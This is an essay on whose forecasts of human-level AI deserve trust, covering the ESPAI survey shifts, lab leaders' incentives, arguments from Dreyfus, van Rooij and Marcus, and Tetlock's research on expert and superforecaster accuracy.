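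This method gives extreme answers a lot of weight, which is a mistake if those respondents are overconfident. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to the survey because a single 0% or 100% overrides everyone else's answers, and many respondents' curves reach one or the other. He used the median respondent's probability instead, with "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

The well-known ESPAI result, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, comes from averaging respondents' probability curves and finding the year in which the average crosses 50%. It doesn't mean that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by then, and possibly very few of them would have named that year.

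### The thirteen-year shift

The curve crossed 50% in 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved one year earlier over six years, then thirteen years earlier over about fourteen months. The date for automating all occupations moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain this. AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample. People who joined the field because of ChatGPT can't explain much either. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and AI Impacts invited people who had published that year, so nearly all of them were already in the field.

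The shift most likely happened because researchers changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. This was sensible, but they were surprised by products that anyone could use. If researchers had known much more than the public about what was coming, some of the shift should have shown up in the 2022 survey, and almost none did. A few hundred people at the leading labs may well have known more, but they were too few to move the average.

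It's also odd that the dates for particular abilities barely moved. ESPAI asks about dozens of tasks, such as folding laundry, and 32 of them appeared in both surveys. Researchers gave dates for these that were one year earlier on average, and gave later dates for 11 of them. These dates moved less than the distant ones partly because most were less than ten years away and had less room to move. Still, the distant dates seem to partly reflect researchers' general mood about AI, as Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years probably reflected his mood about flying.

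### What company heads predict

Company heads give much earlier dates than the experts on the LEAP panel. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's early results, says that the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The year 2026 is nearly over. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert put AGI at 2050.

Differences in definition explain some of the gap. HLMI covers every task, including surgery and electrical wiring, while a company head who says "human-level" may be thinking only of work done on a computer. But the LEAP definition also leaves out physical work, and LEAP's experts still said 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be a few years after AGI arrives. Even so, it's hard to explain the gap between 2029 and 2050 by definitions alone,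 so the two groups do seem to expect different things.

Some senior technical staff sound like the company heads. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Shengjia Zhao, one of the signatories, wrote that the leading companies nearly have AI that beats the most able humans by almost any measure of intelligence. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote in another comment that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, even though she kept updating her predictions. This counts against the view that builders know best, because a forecaster with good information shouldn't keep being surprised in the same direction. But because progress kept being faster than Chan expected, her experience is also a reason to think that builders' dates have been too late.

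### The wording of the question

The wording of a survey question can shift the forecast by more than a decade. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI at about 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed periods put it at about 2057. Wording also affected forecasts for narrower tasks. For automating a shop assistant's work, the median respondent given fixed periods put the chance at 50% by 2043, but about 85% of those asked to name the year for a 50% chance chose an earlier one. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. AI Impacts uses both and gives them equal weight.

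The choice between tasks and occupations makes an even bigger difference. The report on the 2023 survey gives a date for each, but people who cite it tend to choose the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the report and found seven that mentioned either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He thinks the two questions ask the same thing in different ways, so he combined the results with equal weight and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

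This combined forecast summarises researchers' opinions more fairly than 2047 alone. It isn't clearly a better prediction, since one of the two questions may confuse people, and averaging a confused answer with a clear one would make the forecast worse. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the change. He would rather people quoted the range from 2048 to 2103 than any single year.

The survey's defenders argue more convincingly that wording can't explain changes between surveys that use the same wording. Even the respondents who were asked about fixed periods in 2023, and so gave later dates, put HLMI only 34 years away, compared with 37 in the combined figure for 2022. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, so ESPAI is more useful for showing which way opinion is moving than for choosing a date.

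Some respondents dislike the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds more generally to complaints about speculation. She says that governments have to guess about the future anyway, and that many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't make the 2047 forecast any more reliable, and Grace herself calls the results rough estimates.

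### People who expect AI soon choose to build it

Someone who thinks AGI is close has more reason to work on it than someone who thinks it is a century away. Lab staff told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs.

Self-selection alone could create a large difference of opinion between AI lab staff and other computer scientists. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists are choosing jobs, and 200 of them expect AGI within ten years. If 40% of those 200 join AI labs and 10% of the other 800 do, the labs hire 80 people from each group. Half of the lab staff expect AGI within ten years, compared with a fifth of all 1,000, before any of them has seen an unreleased model.

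We can therefore learn little from a gap between labs and universities alone. We would learn much more by asking the same people before they joined a lab and again two years later. If they came to expect AGI sooner than similar people who had stayed at universities, that would be evidence that they had learned something inside, though they might also just have picked up their colleagues' opinions. Former staff, who had the access but no longer work there, offer a weaker test. The four interviewed by Field and colleagues had mixed views on whether the path was clear. But four is a very small sample, former staff's knowledge goes out of date quickly, and doubters may be more likely to leave.

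ESPAI has a version of the same problem. Even if every AI researcher replied, the survey would still miss everyone who had found AI unpromising and gone into another field. Sarma and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The bias can't be overwhelming, though, because a group made up mainly of strong believers in AI would hardly have put the automation of all occupations as late as 2116.

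### Money and reputation

Company heads also gain from predicting short timelines, because investors pay more for a company that might have AGI in three years than for one that might have it in thirty. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that managing investors' expectations is central to raising it.

Academics also have incentives, but theirs favor skepticism. One professor said that in universities "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of AI rapidly improving itself risk looking like crackpots, and a lab researcher said that people in universities worry about losing funding over it. Discounting the labs' opinions for bias while treating academics as neutral would therefore be a mistake.

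Another reply is that people who only wanted to sell AI wouldn't ask governments to restrain it. By September 2026 AI labs were asking for such restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. A cynic could answer that warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and that a slowdown does a company little harm if its rivals slow down too. The requests do make it more likely that these people believe what they say, but sincere people can still be badly wrong about something they have staked their careers on.

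Commercial interest makes some statements from company heads more useful than others. Start again with a 20% chance that AGI is near, and suppose that 90% of company heads would say "soon" if it were near and 70% would say so even if it were far:

A head says "soon": 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.56) ≈ 24%

A head says "not soon": 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.24) ≈ 8%

The numbers are invented, but whenever people have a strong reason to say one thing, their saying it is weak evidence, much weaker than if they said the opposite. By the same reasoning, an academic known for scepticism who starts to say AI will arrive soon deserves more attention than a company head who has been saying so for years.

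### Specialists and the whole field

Specialists may not know how fast the whole field is moving. The median ESPAI respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for only five years. Respondents also seem to know little about what their colleagues think. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, yet opinions varied very widely. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

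Knowing a job well may even make it seem harder to automate. When AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that machines would take over last, the most common category of answer, with 91 responses, was computing and mathematics. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house (in 17 years) before it could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (in 19 years). They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it took under three. The people Field and colleagues interviewed, who had thought more about automating AI research, mostly expected coding and AI research to be among the earlier jobs to be automated.

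The usual defence is that the errors of many specialists cancel out. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. But that works only if the errors point in different directions. Respondents' answers change with the wording of the question, which shows that many of them make the same error, and surveying another thousand wouldn't remove it. Lab staff have a similar problem, because the interviewees mostly said their colleagues shared their views.

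Specialists might still be good at forecasting progress in their own fields, but ESPAI wasn't designed to test this. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent only four of the 39 tasks, so a robotics researcher might have had to forecast when AI would prove new theorems. A fairer test would be to ask robotics researchers about robots and then check whether their forecasts were more accurate than everyone else's.

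## The view that people who study minds know best

Some psychologists and philosophers argue that forecasting human-level AI requires an understanding of human thought, which few AI builders have studied. Builders know how good their machines are and how fast they're improving, but they can't say how long the machines will take to match human thought without knowing what it involves. Someone who has studied it may see that the goal is further off than it looks.

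AI's founders did misjudge the goal. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and quotes histories of the field that explain the founders' optimism. Many founders thought that understanding the essence of great chess would mean understanding the core of human intelligence. A psychologist could have pointed out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional. Some founders also expected to learn within a few years how people think. These beliefs about minds made human-level AI look much closer than it was.

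Even so, knowing how people think can help only with judging the difficulty of the work, not its speed.

### Hubert Dreyfus on rules and chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI programs of the time worked by applying explicit rules to symbols, and Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work this way. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her. Once she is experienced, she changes gear without thinking, and if someone asks for her rule, she can only repeat the one she used as a beginner. Dreyfus concluded that programmers would not capture experts' skill by writing down the experts' rules.

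Dreyfus also argued that rules never say enough about when to apply them. Drivers should stop at a red light unless the light is broken, a police officer is waving them through, or an ambulance needs to get past. A programmer can add a rule for each exception, but then needs more rules for deciding which exception matters. People escape this regress because they usually see at once what is relevant. Dreyfus thought this ability came from having a body, needs and a lifetime among other people, which no list of facts could replace.

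The philosopher Jerry Fodor later made a related argument about the "frame problem", which is how to work out which of the things one knows are relevant to the matter at hand. No known method solves the general form of this problem in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, treats Fodor's argument as showing only that human-level language may be impossible for a computer, because Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve the problem exactly. If people manage with approximate solutions, a machine might too.

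Dreyfus was right about rule-based AI. He warned that early successes on small, tidy problems were not the first steps towards general intelligence, and by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned how hard general intelligence would be to achieve. Rule-based programs became popular again in the 1980s, and one saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, but it only configured computer orders. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticism the most substantive of the early years and guesses that it would have persuaded him at the time.

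Dreyfus's critics cite chess against him. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program from MIT beat him. His opponents often said he had declared computer chess impossible. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs that existed, which is a fair defence of what he wrote. His scepticism was also a better guide to the timing than the optimism of Herbert Simon, who studied minds as well as building AI. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would win the world championship within ten years, but it took forty.

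Dreyfus thought chess was hard for programs because strong players first sense which part of the board matters and only then calculate moves, and programs couldn't do the first part. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but a machine didn't need to play that way to win.

His argument against rules also has little bearing on neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus had separate doubts about those, and they didn't soften with time. In November 2012, Müller and Bostrom sent his group a questionnaire on AI timelines for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He refused to take part and complained that the questions showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". That same year, a neural network made a breakthrough in recognising photographs,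 and deep learning took off. Dreyfus had correctly predicted that one method would fail, and he then seems to have expected every other method to fail too.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

The most ambitious recent argument from people who study minds is mathematical. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that nobody can build a human-like AI by training it on human behaviour in any realistic amount of time. They call the task intractable, which means that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that only tiny cases are feasible. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps, an input of length 10 takes about a thousand steps and an input of length 100 takes about 10³⁰. (Like most such results, theirs assumes that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists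 believe but nobody had proved when they wrote.)

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect flawless records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia wants a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that takes a situation *s* and produces a behaviour *A(s)*. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* is the set that a person might show in situation *s*, the program succeeds if

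Pr[*A(s)* is in *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the score a program would get by choosing at random. If a person might do either of two things out of eight, it is 25%. The term ε(*n*) is the margin by which Ingenia's program has to beat chance. It can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as *n*, the length of the description of the situation, grows. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this extremely low standard for "human-like" so that failing to meet it would be more damning.

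The proof works by contradiction:

1. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver sees examples, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The solver has to say which.
2. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the examples from the puzzle, as though they were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
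3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one. Either way, Ingenia's method has solved the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible, so no such method exists.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole human capacity such as language or reasoning. They call today's systems "decoys", which seem human only until someone tests them carefully.

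Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap at the second step. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof assumes that this method will also work on data from almost any source, including patterns that no human would produce. Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess. So van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, and computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s.

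Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" with "labelled photographs". The same proof would then show that no computer can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to sort years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

This objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour hard to learn, not that it is easy. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and show that human behaviour contains important patterns that no suitable method could learn. "Suitable" matters because a network designed for images can quickly learn what a blind search would never find.

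In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, our existence would be an almost impossible stroke of luck, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human-level AI can never exist. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, who were writing about the next few decades, because evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from recordings of people.

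Even if van Rooij and colleagues' proof had been correct, it would have had little bearing on most timelines, because it concerns whether a machine behaves like a person. ESPAI's definition of HLMI covers only how well and how cheaply a machine does its tasks. A machine can meet that definition while behaving very differently from a person, just as Deep Blue won at chess without playing like a human.

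The same methods also cast doubt on how well anyone knows how minds work. Patricia Rich, one of van Rooij's co-authors, and other colleagues have used complexity theory to study a different imaginary scientist, Dr Conjectura, who tries to infer how a mind works from its behaviour. According to Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), they proved that Conjectura's task is intractable too. That proof may have weaknesses of its own. But van Rooij and colleagues accept that countless different processes could produce the same behaviour, that theories of human capacities will always be conjectures, and that cognitive science has to go slowly. If so, the people who study minds don't yet know how a mind works, and they can't be very confident about how long it will take to build one.

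### Gary Marcus and the missing abilities

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, bases his argument on things that AI systems can't reliably do. He thinks neural networks are good at learning associations between things they have seen together, but bad at applying abstract rules to things they haven't seen. For example, anyone who understands that "A and B" implies "A" can apply that rule to any two statements, however strange. Marcus thinks AI needs built-in machinery for handling symbols in this way, and that making networks bigger won't supply it.

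Dreyfus thought AI would fail because it relied on symbols and rules, while Marcus thinks it will fail without them. Both reasoned from how people think. They could both be partly right, but someone who decides to trust people who study minds still has to choose which of them to believe.

In 2025 Marcus emphasized an experiment by Apple researchers, who tested leading AI models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With seven discs the models got less than 80% right, and Marcus said a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve the puzzle. The shortest solution takes 127 moves, but the same simple procedure works for any number of discs, so the failures suggest that the models weren't following it reliably. But a short computer program solves the puzzle perfectly, so a model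 that can write and run one doesn't need to work through the moves itself, and most employers wouldn't care which method it used.

Lists of missing abilities are useful because other people can check them. They are much less useful for predicting dates, because an ability that is missing today may take six months or thirty years to build. To make a forecast, Marcus must also claim that current methods can't supply what is missing. In an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, he said that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026 is strong evidence against this. But companies now add tools and other techniques to their language models, so Marcus could still be right about language models on their own.

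Marcus's clearest failure was on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make dramatic progress in the subject, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts Schmidt among the few people who saw this progress coming.

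"Pure fantasy" can hardly mean a probability above 5%, and a 5% forecast of something that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.90. Marcus wasn't unusual in being surprised, since most AI researchers expected such results to take decades. But his mistake is worse than theirs in one way, because he knew of a specific forecast that turned out right and dismissed it. One exchange can't settle whether Marcus is a worse forecaster than Schmidt, who also had a commercial interest in AI. It does count against the theory behind the dismissal, because research mathematics seems to need the abstract reasoning that Marcus thought neural networks lacked.

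A defender of Marcus could say that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof, so an AI can make millions of attempts and learn from them. That may well be true, and it would leave his doubts about messier work intact. But it would also mean that forecasters couldn't have used his theory to tell which abilities AI was close to gaining, which is what they need to know.

Some AI builders have similar doubts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that human-level intelligence requires an internal model of how the world works. Guerzhoy examined LeCun's argument and many others, and found that a surprising number amount to the claim that a network could in principle have an ability but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data. Companies test that claim whenever they train a larger model. If people who study minds are right about what a network can't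 learn, builders will probably see the evidence first.

### Whether a builder needs a theory of the mind

This view assumes that people have to understand a thing before they can build a machine to match it. Many inventions show that this isn't true in general. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and the Wright brothers had to understand wings but didn't need a theory of birds.

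Training a neural network resembles breeding in this respect. The builder chooses a measure of success, such as predicting the next word or producing a proof that passes a computer check. The network makes an attempt, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it so that it would have scored slightly better, and the process repeats. The builder has to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to know how a person, or even the network, would find one. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that AI has become extraordinarily capable without the scientific foundations of a mature discipline, partly through "alchemical" experimentation, a comparison Dreyfus had used as an insult.

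For a long time, AI experts themselves expected to need a theory of the mind. At a conference in 2006 to mark fifty years of AI research, organisers asked the audience when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. About half of the 89 who voted said it would take a century or more, or would never happen. When Müller and Bostrom later asked 170 respondents, most of them computer scientists, which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, the most popular answer was cognitive science. They could choose as many as they liked:

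| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Methods that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |

The last three of these, together, have produced most of the progress since. HLMI doesn't exist yet, so cognitive science may still turn out to be essential. But anyone in 2012 who expected capable AI only after psychologists had explained the mind would have been far too pessimistic. AI now also influences cognitive science. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that researchers who study people should take lessons from AI about how much the scale and richness of experience matter.

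The best answer from people who study minds is that a system can give the right results without having the ability that normally produces them. A student who memorises past exam papers may do well until the examiner writes a new kind of question. Similarly, an AI could do well on tests that resemble its training and fail on unfamiliar cases.

If one situation in fifty is unfamiliar, an AI that handles every familiar situation correctly but gets half of the unfamiliar ones wrong will score 99% on a typical test. In a job where it has to deal with 200 situations before anyone checks its work, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, assuming mistakes are independent. A person who is right 99.9% of the time would score less than one percentage point higher on the test but has an 82% chance of making no mistakes on the job, so only the person can do it unsupervised.

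Whether AI has the underlying ability matters little for forecasts of benchmark scores, or of work that is easy to check, such as proofs and much computer code. It matters much more for forecasts about automating whole occupations, where an employer may keep a human in the job because of rare but expensive mistakes. The time horizons that METR measures are a partial check, because a longer task gives an AI more chances to meet something unfamiliar. Those horizons have kept growing, which suggests either that AI has at least some of the ability or that lacking it matters less than critics expected.

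Definitions matter most in forecasts about machines with minds like ours, and people who study minds disagree about what counts as such a mind. Van Rooij and colleagues think today's systems are nothing like us. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, reviews research on human and machine cognition and disputes the usual contrast between human understanding and machine pattern matching, arguing that people also rely heavily on statistics, association and approximation.

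### What the surveys show

Müller and Bostrom come closest to directly comparing builders with people whose interest in minds is more theoretical. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. Their definition of HLMI was easier to meet than the one ESPAI later used. The table gives the median answers.

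| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The philosophers and theorists mostly did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would be easy. Dreyfus had been one of their main speakers. Yet their even-odds date was two years earlier than that of the top AI authors. The AGI conference group stands out. Its members mostly did technical work and were committed to building general AI, which fits the self-selection seen at AI companies.

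The philosophers' date might be later if more of them had answered. Dreyfus was one of 45, out of 88, who didn't take part. If all 45 expected HLMI after 2048, only about a quarter of the whole group thought it as likely as not by that year. Müller and Bostrom pressed 11 of the 45 to respond and got one more answer, which was 55 years later than the group's median. Two extra answers from the top AI authors were earlier than their group's median. Three answers are far too few to correct the results, but the true gap between philosophers and builders could easily be larger than the table shows. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 4% of all respondents did for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question.

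Of the 170 responses, only 14 came from psychologists and cognitive scientists and three from biologists and neuroscientists, and Müller and Bostrom don't report these groups' dates separately. It isn't yet possible to tell which group forecast best, either. All four of the 10% dates passed without HLMI, so each group gets the same excellent Brier score of 0.01 for that part of its forecast. The 50% dates can't be scored until the 2040s unless HLMI arrives first.

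For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people early in 2025 about when a computer system would first have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that system. This question is much closer to the expertise of people who study minds. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought that simulated brains were the best candidates for experience in principle, but that a system built by machine learning would probably have it first, so most didn't expect builders to wait for a full account of the brain.

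Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Their survey's dates are also for digital minds rather than AGI, and a machine could do every job without experiencing anything. Most participants (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to come before AGI. Nobody knows how to score forecasts about digital minds, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. The median participant gave a 4.5% chance that digital minds would exist by 2025, and people who study minds would still disagree about whether that happened.

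Caviola and Saad also asked participants to predict their peers' answers, which can be scored now, and looked at whether the people who predicted well had different expectations about digital minds. The scores are a useful check on whether experts know what their field thinks, which many AI researchers seem not to. They can't show who is right about digital minds, because someone can predict colleagues' opinions perfectly and share all their mistakes.

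The year 2050 also comes up suspiciously often. It was the median date for HLMI among top AI authors in 2013, and for digital minds in Caviola and Saad's survey. A larger survey they cite found the same median for AI with subjective experience, among both AI researchers and the American public. In 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave it as their median for AGI. These are different events, and the respondents ranged from leading computer scientists to members of the public. They may all have good reasons for choosing 2050, but it is also a round number and comfortably far away.

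## The view that outsiders with forecasting records know best

Some of the people who chose 2050 may not have worked the date out. People who trust forecasters over experts think that working out a date is a separate skill. A good forecaster looks up how often similar things have happened, turns a hunch into a number and revises it when news arrives. People don't learn this from a doctorate in machine learning or psychology, but anyone can identify good forecasters by comparing their predictions with what happened.

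Part of the skill is arithmetic that many people get wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe two common shortcuts for turning an annual probability into a cumulative one. Given a 1% chance each year for 100 years, some people add up the years and get 100%, and others in effect average them and get 1%. An AGI timeline is also a cumulative forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance each year should give it about 53% within 25 years, and knowing how neural networks work doesn't help with that calculation.

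### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years checking the predictions of 284 people who forecast politics or economics as part of their work, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that most had a doctorate and that they averaged 12 years' experience. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock collected about 28,000 of these predictions.

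Tetlock compared the experts with two simple forecasting methods. One gave every outcome the same one-in-three chance and was later nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee. The other predicted that whatever had been happening would continue. Dan Gardner and Tetlock report in *About this Issue* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert did slightly better than the first method and slightly worse than the second. Formal statistical models did best. The experts were also no more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

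Tetlock found that forecasting accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on what they knew. Experts who drew on many small ideas, whom he called foxes, forecast better than those who applied one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs. Foxes also learned more when events went against them. According to Collins, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* notes that experts who appeared often in the news tended to forecast less accurately than less famous colleagues. This should worry anyone who gets their AI timelines from famous people, since many of them, both optimists and sceptics, became famous for one big idea.

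The experts in Tetlock's study did far better than the Berkeley undergraduates he also tested, so the study doesn't prove that experts know nothing, though people often cite it that way. The experts' real competition was well-informed people from other fields. Gardner and Tetlock think that accuracy in politics stops improving at about the level of someone who reads a good newspaper attentively, and that a doctorate adds almost nothing after that. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity, and many probably answered without much thought.

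### The tournaments and the superforecasters

A tournament gives people a reason to forecast carefully. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had five research teams compete to forecast hundreds of events, such as clashes in the East China Sea or changes of leader in Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The method beat a simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

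Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back in the second year. But by then they were also working with other excellent forecasters, and they knew that the project had singled them out. Tetlock and Mellers's group admits that it doesn't know how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same treatment.

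Forecasting can also be taught, at least a little. A training module that took about an hour made people roughly 10% more accurate, and working in teams or prediction markets added about another 10%. The largest gain, about 35%, came from better ways of combining forecasts. The project gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast further from 50%. This last step makes sense if people know different things, because when five forecasters each arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%.

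None of this shows that superforecasters beat domain experts, because the tournament mostly compared forecasters with other forecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a literature review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, found few studies that compare the two groups directly. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters outperformed the experts by about 3%.

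Superforecasters' reported 30% advantage over intelligence analysts, who had secret information, seems to come largely from the statistical method used to combine the forecasts. The review traces the figure to a study that compared a prediction market among analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best statistical combination, which included thousands of ordinary forecasters. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of their forecasts did noticeably worse. Experts' forecasts can be combined with the same statistical method.

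### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters with excellent intuition. They set out to write about their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because it resembles others that did. This works only if the environment is regular enough to give reliable signs and the person has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

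Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He found expertise in astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. People do better when what they are judging doesn't change, when the task repeats and when they can break it into parts.

AI researchers do some tasks that meet these conditions and others that don't. Debugging a training run means finding out why a neural network isn't learning properly.

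| Condition | Debugging a training run | Predicting next year's benchmark score | Predicting the date of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular environment | Mostly. The same faults recur and leave similar traces | Partly. Scores follow trends until a new method arrives or the test gets too easy | Nobody knows, since it has never happened |
| Practice | Many runs a year | Dozens of benchmarks, but few results a year for each | None |
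| Quick feedback | Minutes to days | Months to a year | Possibly decades |
| Clear feedback | The network's error falls or it doesn't | A published number | People may disagree about whether AGI has arrived |

An experienced engineer's hunch about a failing run therefore deserves a lot of trust, though somewhat less for the very largest runs, which few people have practised on. A researcher could become good at predicting benchmark scores by writing forecasts down and checking them, but would learn little without checking. Nobody has had the feedback needed to develop an intuition for the date of AGI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) goes through a longer list of conditions, based partly on Shanteau's work, and finds only one that clearly favours people predicting AI dates, which is that everybody expects them to make some errors.

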